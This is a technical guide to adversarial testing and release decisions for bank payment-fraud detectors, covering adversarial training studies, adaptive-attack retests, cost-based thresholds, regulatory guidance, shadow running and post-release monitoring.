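Suppose a model declines orders over €500 from unfamiliar devices. The search finds that frauds of €480 pass, and training on them lowers the limit to €400. The next search finds that frauds of €390 pass. After each round, the model catches more disguised fraud but also flags more honest customers who spend those amounts, which is why adversarial training often makes a model worse when nobody is attacking it.

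Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training of a neural network takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. Using attacks that obey the rules of the data adds to this, because they took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as simpler ones. Adversarial retraining takes less computation because it generates the altered records only once, but it doesn't train the model on attacks against its updated version.

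Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic attacks that take little compute could replace realistic ones in training. Training on the unrealistic attacks protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but it had limited benefit on text and none on malware, however many examples the model saw. The unrealistic malware attacks changed the records in different directions from the realistic ones, and by much smaller amounts. A bank should therefore not assume that training on a standard attack designed for images will protect a payment detector.

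### Carrying an attack through the feature calculations

A thief cannot set an aggregated feature directly, and a simulated attack that does so may give it a value that no series of payments could produce. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore altered the raw payment and updated the aggregated features to match.

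Each alteration had a cost, scaled so that making every change at its maximum would total 100. The costs were 3 for changing the network address, 4 for the location, up to 18 for the time, up to 26 for the amount, 33 for a new card number, and 49 for an entirely different card. Interviews with fraud experts informed these figures, but Melo and colleagues describe them as illustrative.

The software could calculate some effects exactly. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200, including a current payment of 100, reducing that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Switching cards resets the count of the card's recent payments to 1. Changing the time is harder because other payments enter or leave the period the feature covers. For busy merchants, the software looked up the average value at the new hour. For features based on few payments, such as those of a single card, it used a separate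 model to estimate the new value. Melo and colleagues dropped the features they could not estimate well, and doing so did not significantly weaken the original detector.

The experiment used gradient-boosted trees and about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The first ten weeks of payments were used for training, the next four for tuning and the last six for testing. In each round, the chosen setup attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data. Performance was measured as the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%, the range in which fraud detectors usually operate.

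Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderately large attacks. Under very aggressive attacks, the original detector did no better than random guessing, while the trained versions performed far better. Without an attack, the trained versions did 4% to 7% worse than the original, which scored 0.42. A 7% loss would lower that score to about 0.39.

A model trained against attacks with a budget of 30, too little for a new card number, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. A bank should therefore base the training budget on its threat model.

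This is good evidence for the method because it comes from real payments and the type of model many banks use. However, the test attacks used the same kinds of change and the same costs as the training attacks. They also altered payments one at a time, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works against a thief who splits one theft into several orders.

### How well the protection transfers

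Fok and colleagues wrote in 2025 that defences such as adversarial training were still largely unexplored for card fraud. A later study, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tried this defence on Lending Club loans by training models on one attack and testing them on others. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for a transformer. Salt-and-pepper noise pushes some inputs to their extreme values, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision.

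| Training data | No attack | FGSM | Salt-and-pepper | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.856 |
| With FGSM attacks | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.894 |
| With salt-and-pepper noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.853 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.875 | 0.917 |

Training the detector on FGSM attacks gave it strong protection against FGSM but none against salt-and-pepper noise. Training it on a mixture of attacks protected it against all three, so a mixture is the safer choice when a bank does not know which method fraudsters will use.

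The 0.980 is suspiciously high, because the model did better under attack than without one. According to the study, FGSM changed the inputs by a fixed amount, and the model learned to recognise the change. Since the attack pushed defaulting borrowers towards approval, the change became a sign of default. A real attacker could remove this clue by varying the size of the changes.

The study also reports that making the models more robust reduced their performance on unaltered records only slightly. The accuracy of the FGSM-trained transformer rose from 82% to 85%, but its recall on defaults fell from 76% to 68%. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, so most of this difference probably came from a shift in the scores. A bank should set the thresholds of a detector and its repaired version to give the same false-positive rate before comparing them.

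### What FraudBench found about defences

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences using attacks that changed only the inputs an attacker controls and repaired each record to satisfy validity rules. The attack on CCFD was unconstrained because CCFD has no meaningful validity rules. The table shows PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
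| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with validity rules. On LCLD it tripled the PR-AUC under attack, to slightly more than the undefended model scored without any attack (0.308). Training on altered records may have improved the model in general, or the attack may have stopped working properly against the new model. The training and test attacks were of the same kind and size, so only a test with a different attack could show which explanation is right.

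Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with that limit. It did not help on any dataset. The attack moved each input by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values would have been well inside the limit. Clipping also removes information about unusually large payments, which may explain why it made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

The ensemble averaged the fraud scores of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. An attacker can get past an average without fooling every model. Suppose three models score a fraud at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. The average is 0.73. If an alteration reduces the first score to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 0.43 and the fraud passes, although two of the three scores are still above 0.5. Models trained on the same payments may also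 share a weakness, so one alteration could lower all three scores.

The ensemble's PR-AUC of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is about what random scoring would give. This is odd because the same kind of ensemble scored 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack, and a more constrained attack would normally do less damage. Zeng and colleagues present the ensemble as a comparison between types of model, not as a defence of the neural network. The ensemble's success on CCFD is also weak evidence, since that test contained only about ten frauds.

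Other ways of combining models may work better. A bank could flag a payment if any of the three models does, so an attacker has to fool them all. But if each model flags a different 0.5% of legitimate payments, the false-positive rate rises to 1.5%. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe earlier work that labels a case "uncertain" when the models disagree, and a bank could refer such payments for review. In their own design, each model sees different inputs and a random selection of models makes each decision, to increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. They tested this design only on synthetic data. With random selection, a declined payment may also pass on a second try, so the bank would need to limit attempts.

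### Why the old attacks are a weak test

Attacks found on the old detector exploit that detector's weaknesses. In the earlier example, the repaired model stops every €480 order, so a test that reuses those orders would find no problem, even though €390 orders now pass. Melo and colleagues expect adversarial examples found before training to differ greatly from those found afterwards.

A proper retest uses adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines these as attacks built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. If the defence changes, the attack must account for the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tests without adaptive attacks as of "very limited utility", because existing attacks and their settings were developed against earlier defences.

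*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to build such attacks. Its researchers read the papers and code for thirteen published defences, looked for reasons why each might fail, and designed attacks to exploit them. A payment tester can do the same:

- If the repair is a rule with a limit, keep each payment just inside the limit.
- If it is training on altered amounts, change the shop or the time instead.
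- If it is a limit on attempts, spread them over more cards and more days.
- If it is a new input, find the cheapest way to imitate a safe value.

Real fraudsters may never learn how the repair works, so the bank should also report results for an attacker without that knowledge.

### A procedure for the retest

Before anyone starts the repair, the bank should set aside some failure modes and attack methods that the repair team will not see. The credit-scoring results show why, since a test with FGSM alone would have made the FGSM-trained model look far safer than it was. After the repair:

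1. Freeze the detector, including its rules and thresholds, and give the testers a full description of the repair.
2. Rerun the old attacks. If they still succeed, the repair has failed.
3. Search for new attacks from the same original frauds, with at least as many attempts as before. Include attacks aimed at the repair.
4. Check the search itself on a weakened copy of the detector. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends building a version that is vulnerable by design. If the search cannot find the known weakness, its failure against the real detector means little.
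5. Test the failure modes that the repair team has not seen.
6. Run the regression suite, a collection of cases that the previous version handled correctly.
7. If the team changes the detector again, repeat the process. Failure modes that the team has now seen move to the regression suite, and new ones take their place.

The regression suite is necessary because a detector's average performance can improve even as it starts failing on cases it used to handle. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers built to resist attack. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, it failed on roughly 2% to 6% of test images that the old model had classified correctly under attack. In one case, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, with the new model correcting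 the old model's errors on 7.2% of the images but making new errors on 6.3%. Training designed to prevent such new errors reduced the 6.3% only to 6.0%.

These figures come from new searches against each model, and a bank should use the same method to count the frauds that its old detector caught but its repaired one misses. Suppose the old detector caught 260 frauds despite every attack, and a new search gets 15 of them past the repaired detector. The testers should list those 15 and look for a common cause.

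As in mutation testing, some of the changes will come from retraining alone, so the bank should compare the changes after the repair with those from retraining the old model without it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) reports that the share of cases a new model gets wrong but the old one got right is often of the same order of magnitude as the gain in accuracy.

The suite should also include results by slice. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict high incomes. Adversarial training greatly improved performance under attack but barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes. With logistic regression, the gap in recall on unaltered records grew from 12 to 17 percentage points, although it varied considerably between runs. When they forced the gap in predictions to shrink, the recall gap reversed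 in favor of women. A bank that checks only one measure of fairness after a repair could miss such a change.

### A repair that blocks new customers

Suppose the card issuer finds that thieves can evade its detector by splitting a purchase into several small orders from a device never used with the card. Testers disguise 400 confirmed frauds this way, and the detector accepts 140. The issuer adds a rule that declines any online order after the third within an hour from an unfamiliar device.

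The table shows the retest, including a revised version of the rule. The legitimate payments are those of one week.

| | Before | With the rule | With the revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks accepted | 140 of 400 | 12 of 400 | 14 of 400 |
| Attacks accepted after a new search | – | 60 of 400 | 66 of 400 |
| False declines, new customers | 200 of 20,000 (1.0%) | 800 (4.0%) | 320 (1.6%) |
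| False declines, other customers | 4,800 of 980,000 (0.49%) | 4,850 (0.49%) | 4,810 (0.49%) |
| False declines, all customers | 5,000 of 1,000,000 (0.50%) | 5,650 (0.57%) | 5,130 (0.51%) |

In the new search, 60 frauds still get past the rule because a thief can place three orders, wait an hour and place three more. Judged only on the original attacks, the rule would seem to block this method almost completely. It still slows the thief down, which gives the cardholder more time to notice.

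The overall false-positive rate rises only from 0.50% to 0.57%, but the rate for new customers quadruples. A new card has no history with any device, and a customer who has just received one may place several orders in an evening. The detector lacks a piece of context that would distinguish these customers from thieves.

The issuer revises the rule to ignore devices that customers have registered in its app. This removes the problem for most new customers, but 4,000 of their 20,000 payments come from customers without a registered device, and the detector still declines 4% of those. The rule alone causes 120 of these false declines a week. Referring those payments to the investigators instead would take up about 17 of their 300 daily checks, not counting any frauds the rule also catches.

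The revised rule also gives criminals a reason to register a device. A thief with only the card details cannot register one, but a caller might persuade the customer to approve theirs. The issuer adds this attack to its failure register, with a test in which the caller registers a device ten minutes before the first order.

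## Deciding whether the detector may go live

The bank should set a pass mark for each measure before anyone sees a result. If a retest shows that a repaired detector accepts 66 of 400 disguised frauds, for example, the bank can't decide from that number alone whether to release it.

### Setting the pass marks first

The people who judge a new detector often want it released. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes "action bias", in which expert reviewers over-score a model, knowingly or not, to speed up its approval. The researchers, most of whom work at the US bank BNY, rate the problem as moderately likely and high in impact, based on their own judgement rather than measurement. Their subject is generative AI, but a team that has spent six months on a fraud detector has the same incentive. The researchers recommend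 rotating reviewers and hiding from them which model they are scoring.

The bank should also limit how many times a detector can be tested. Suppose a substandard detector has a one in five chance of passing a test by luck. If the team can repeat the test on fresh cases until the detector passes, the detector has a 67% chance of passing within five tries. The team should therefore report every run and repeat a failed test only after repairing the detector.

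### Putting a price on each error

Pass marks for missed fraud and false declines depend on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the detector accepts a fraud and *c* the cost of declining a genuine payment. Accepting the payment costs *pL* on average, and declining it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Declining is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

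If a false decline costs €10 and a missed fraud €200, the threshold is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. Among payments right at the threshold, the bank declines 20 genuine ones for every fraud it stops.

The loss usually grows with the payment, so the threshold should be lower for larger payments. With the same €10 cost, the threshold is 17% for a €50 payment and 0.5% for a €2,000 one. A detector with a single threshold will decline too many small payments and accept too many large ones.

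The bank can also refer a payment to an investigator. Suppose each check costs €4 and always gives the right answer. For a €200 payment, referring is cheaper than accepting when *p* is above 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and cheaper than declining when *p* is below 1 − 4 ÷ 10, or 60%. The bank should therefore accept below 2%, refer between 2% and 60%, and decline above 60%. When the investigators have no time left, the 4.8% threshold applies again.

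The rule works only if the score is a true probability. A model trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments will give scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic. To check, the tester can take the payments that scored about 5% and see whether about 5% of them were fraudulent.

An accurate fraud probability can become wrong when fraudsters adapt. Suppose 10,000 payments of €200 score 2%, and 200 of them are frauds. Accepting them all costs €40,000 and declining them all costs €98,000, so the detector should accept them. Fraudsters then learn to disguise 600 more frauds so that they also score 2%. The true fraud rate rises to 7.5%, and accepting the payments now costs €160,000, more than declining them. The model keeps scoring these payments at 2% until fraud reports arrive and the bank retrains it. If the bank lowers the threshold instead, fraudsters can aim for a lower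 score. The cost rule is therefore suitable for setting a threshold on ordinary payments, but the attack tests give a better estimate of losses once fraudsters adapt.

### How the cost of a false decline changes the choice

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, compared a new model with the system then in use at the Spanish bank BBVA. They had about 900 million card transactions from three years. Their software generated over 200 inputs, many from each card's history, and a random forest used these to score payments. They tested the model on 1.852 million transactions, first with a threshold that caught about 89% of frauds, then with one that gave more weight to large payments.

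| | False declines | Missed frauds | Cost of false declines | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

With the first threshold, the new model cut false declines by more than 80% but cost more overall, because the frauds it missed were much larger. With the second, it cut false declines by 54% and saved about €190,000.

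This result depends on the assumption that false declines cost very little. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the blocked sales would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose only its 1.75% fee on the rest. That comes to about €1.10 per false decline for BBVA's system. If each false decline cost €10, the totals would be about €3.0 million for BBVA's system, €1.17 million for the first threshold and €1.40 million for the second. The first threshold becomes the cheapest once a false decline costs more than about €7.

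The test payments also came only from cards with at least one fraudulent payment, so about 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.014% in the full dataset. The new model's precision on the test payments was 41% at the first threshold. If its false-positive rate were the same on all cards, its precision on the full dataset would be about 0.4%.

Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 industry estimate of $118 billion in wrongly blocked sales, against $9 billion in actual card fraud. In the same survey, 32% of shoppers stopped using a merchant after a decline. These figures describe merchants' lost sales, not a bank's lost profit, and newer public figures are hard to find, so a bank should measure what wrongly blocked payments cost it. It can take genuine customers whose payments scored just above or just below the threshold and compare the two groups' card spending over the next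 three months.

### What a clean test proves

If a detector misses a share *q* of frauds, the chance that it catches all *n* frauds in a random test is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 60 frauds and a miss rate of 4.9%, that chance is 5%. Catching all 60 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. If the detector misses none, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 frauds, all caught, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 60 raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

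The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the payments the detector will screen. Sixty orders by one thief on one card are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than to 60.

It also fails when an attacker chooses the cases. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to disguise a certain fraud, and the detector misses ten of them. A random test of 60 has a 94% chance of finding none of the ten, but a fraudster who finds one can use it every time, and the detector will then miss all of that fraudster's payments. If an attack search finds nothing, the bank has learned only that this search failed with this number of attempts. Only an exact search can rule out a successful disguise within the limits it covers, and the model must be small enough for one.

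Badagi and colleagues point out that when a detector includes a language model, the supplier can update that model without telling the bank, so a system that passes today may fail tomorrow. They regard one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence.

### A release decision on one page

The hypothetical card issuer has repaired its detector and finished testing. The average results look good, with 81% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.51%. The table shows the other results the person deciding on release needs to see.

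| Measure | Pass mark, set in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register coverage | Tests run for 90% of entries, including all with a severity of 9 or 10 | 20 of 21 (95%), but slow poisoning (severity 9) is untested | Fail |
| Worst slice | No slice has a false-positive rate above 1.5% | New customers: 1.6% | Fail |
| Valid evasion rate | The detector accepts at most 20% of disguised frauds | 66 of 400 (16.5%) | Pass |
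| Planted faults | The tests catch at least 90% | 17 of 18 (94%) | Pass |
| Open failures | None with a severity of 9 or 10 | One: the system accepts payments by default when the model is slow (severity 9) | Fail |

The issuer should not release this version. It narrowly fails on new customers, and if nobody had set a limit beforehand, someone would probably have proposed 2%. The failure is also easy to fix, because the false-positive rate for new customers returns to 1.0% if the detector refers payments the new rule catches instead of declining them.

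The issuer can fix the open failure by making the system decline online payments above €100 whenever the model does not respond. Staff can repeat the slow-model test in an afternoon. Each repair changes the detector, so staff also need to rerun the regression suite and search for new attacks, such as €99 orders during an outage.

The slow-poisoning test takes longer because it requires 15 retrainings. If the issuer can't wait, it could release the detector with retraining switched off until the test is finished, since this kind of poisoning works only through retraining. But the detector would fall behind as payments change, so the exception should expire after, say, eight weeks. Someone outside the development team should approve it in writing.

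If the issuer refuses a release, the old detector stays in service, so the issuer should run it through the same tests. If the old detector accepts 140 of the 400 disguised frauds, a delay of several months to perfect its replacement could do more harm than a limited release.

### Averages and blocking rules

Some organisations combine such results into one score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index for AI agents that combines four scores, each from 0 to 100, for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and information, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it.

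The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. With scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, the ordinary average is 76 and the geometric mean is 64. If the pass mark were 60, the agent would pass by either method despite its score of 20.

The index therefore adds "hard block" rules. A critical safety failure, for example, caps the total below the level needed for release, however high the other scores are. Missing evidence in any of the four areas also blocks release. Under a similar rule, the card issuer's slow-model failure would block release on its own.

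Bousetouane has a commercial interest in the index because he or she works at ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software implements it. The validation experiment checked whether agents with lower scores failed more on unseen tests from that same software. The agents were in healthcare and finance, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about payment detectors. The case for blocking rules rests more on the arithmetic of averages, which anyone can check, than on this experiment.

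Rules that block release can also discourage accurate ratings and thorough testing. If a severity of 9 blocks release and 8 does not, the team has a reason to rate failures as 8, so someone outside the team should assign the ratings. A rule that blocks release after any missed fraud would discourage thorough testing because more test cases make a miss more likely. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 60 fraud cases and a 95% chance of missing at least one of 300. The rule should instead apply to a confirmed failure mode, such as accepting every payment during an outage, or to a miss rate above a set limit.

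### What supervisors require

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeats this exception. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that it applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. A bank that also used its fraud scores to set credit limits would need to check whether the exception still applied.

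Unlike the Act, the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk duties for credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

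Banks must still comply with other laws despite the exception. Shelby explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act already sets binding rules on testing, incident reporting and supplier oversight for AI systems that support a financial service.

Shelby describes a similar arrangement in the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority has decided against AI-specific rules and relies on existing ones, including the binding operational resilience rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority sets out what it expects of banks that use models in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement applies to any technology, but its drafters deliberately covered factors relevant to AI.

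US supervisors rely mainly on guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces guidance from 2011. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

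Several of its recommendations match the procedure for testing a fraud detector:

- Independent experts with enough authority to bring about changes should challenge the model.
- Validation should generally come before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.
- The bank should compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and consider changes when the errors exceed its own performance thresholds.
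- The same principles apply to models from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance covers only part of a typical detector. It includes statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents. A bank could follow it exactly and validate its gradient-boosted trees without validating the hand-written rules that override them or the language model that reviews alerts.

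The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI (OCC, 2026). It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and lists payments and fraud detection among the uses covered. The OCC advises judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure rather than by its technical sophistication, so a crude rule that declines payments automatically may need more testing than a language model that only drafts notes.

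Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. But guidance can still affect banks in practice. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that Congress's audit office judged the 2011 guidance to be, in effect, a rule. The article says examiners will probably keep asking banks how they test and monitor their AI systems.

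### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new detector scores live payments while the old one still makes every decision. This reveals problems that tests on past data can miss, such as fields that arrive blank, slow responses, or inputs that the live software calculates differently from the training software.

It also shows where the two detectors disagree. Suppose the issuer processes a million payments in a week, with these results:

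| | New detector would accept | New detector would decline |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector accepted | 993,000 | 1,200 |
| Old detector declined | 1,800 | 4,000 |

The 1,200 payments that only the new detector would decline have gone through. Within a couple of months, the issuer will know which of them cardholders disputed, and can count the extra frauds the new detector would have caught and the extra false declines it would have made. The 1,800 payments that only the old detector declined never went through, so cardholders will have nothing to dispute. Some may be frauds that the new detector would miss, so the issuer has to ask a sample of those customers whether they attempted the payments.

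Shadow running can't show how people respond to the new detector. Customers whose payments it would decline don't call to complain, and thieves have no reason to change their methods.

### Staged release

After shadow running, the bank can let the new detector make decisions on a small share of payments and increase the share in stages, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. It should split payments between the old and new detectors by card, so that all payments on a card go to the same detector during a stage. Otherwise, a thief whose payment is declined could try again with the same card and reach the other detector.

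The early stages can reveal a surge in false declines within hours, but they contain too few frauds to measure recall. If the issuer's million weekly payments had the official EEA fraud rate for remote card payments, a stage covering 1% of payments would include about seven frauds a week. Collecting the 97 frauds needed for a reasonably precise estimate would take 14 weeks. At 10%, it would take about ten days, plus the time cardholders take to report the frauds.

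A good result on 1% of cards is also weak evidence that the detector will withstand adaptive fraudsters, who gain little from studying it while it protects so few cards. The bank should run a fresh attack search before the last rollout stage and monitor the detector closely for several months afterward.

The bank should decide in advance what would make it return to the old detector. For example, it could switch back if false declines in any slice double for two hours, or if the model fails to answer 1% of requests. A named person on each shift needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting. The old detector's thresholds and feature calculations must also remain available, and staff should practise the switch before release. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests that banks document and test how they would suspend and recover their more consequential AI systems.

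### Signs of a failure that the tests missed

Shelby recommends monitoring whether a model responds, what inputs it receives, and how accurate its outputs are. Some warning signs appear within minutes, but those that depend on fraud reports take weeks.

| Signal | Typical delay | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A field is blank more often than usual | Minutes | A fault at a payment processor |
| Declines rise sharply in one slice | Hours | False declines after a change in customers' behaviour |
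| Many payments fall just below a rule's limit | Days | Fraudsters have discovered the limit |
| Investigators clear nearly every referral of one kind | Days | The model gives a circumstance the wrong weight |
| Confirmed frauds had very low scores | Weeks | Evasion, or missing context |
| 10% of payments that scored 5% prove fraudulent | Weeks or months | Concept drift |

More signals bring more false alarms. If the bank checks 20 signals a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about one false alarm every five days. That is manageable, but 500 signals would produce five a day, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

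Random checks of accepted payments can find some of the frauds that nobody reports, but at the overall EEA fraud rate, a sample of 1,000 payments has only about a one-in-seven chance of containing any fraud. Flanagan and colleagues warn that experts who have time to check only a few outputs can miss rare but critical failures. The bank can draw most of its sample from payments that scored just below the threshold and keep a small random sample to look for frauds with low scores. If it records how likely each payment was to be chosen, it can still estimate the total number of missed frauds.

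### Returning incidents to the register

For each incident, staff need the inputs, score, active rules and model version from the moment of the decision. The bank should store these for every payment, because a card's 24-hour count will have changed by the time anyone investigates. Staff can then replay the payment and look for a matching entry in the failure register. If there is none, they add one. If there is one, the next step depends on why it did not prevent the incident:

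- **Nobody ran the test for that entry.** Staff run it now and review the decision to release without it.
- **The detector passed the test for that entry.** The test had too few cases, the wrong expected result or too weak an attack. Staff correct it and check whether other tests share the fault.
- **The bank knew of the failure and accepted the risk.** Staff compare the actual loss with the estimate and raise the severity if the estimate was too low.

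Suppose that, three months after release, thieves are placing gift-card orders of €99 whenever the model is slow. The register has an entry for a slow model, and the detector passed the test for it because the system declined every order above €100. The test didn't measure how many smaller orders a thief could place during an outage. The issuer limits the number of orders, changes the test to send 50 orders of €99 during a simulated outage, and adds the case to the regression suite. The detector has to pass the new test before the next monthly retraining goes live.
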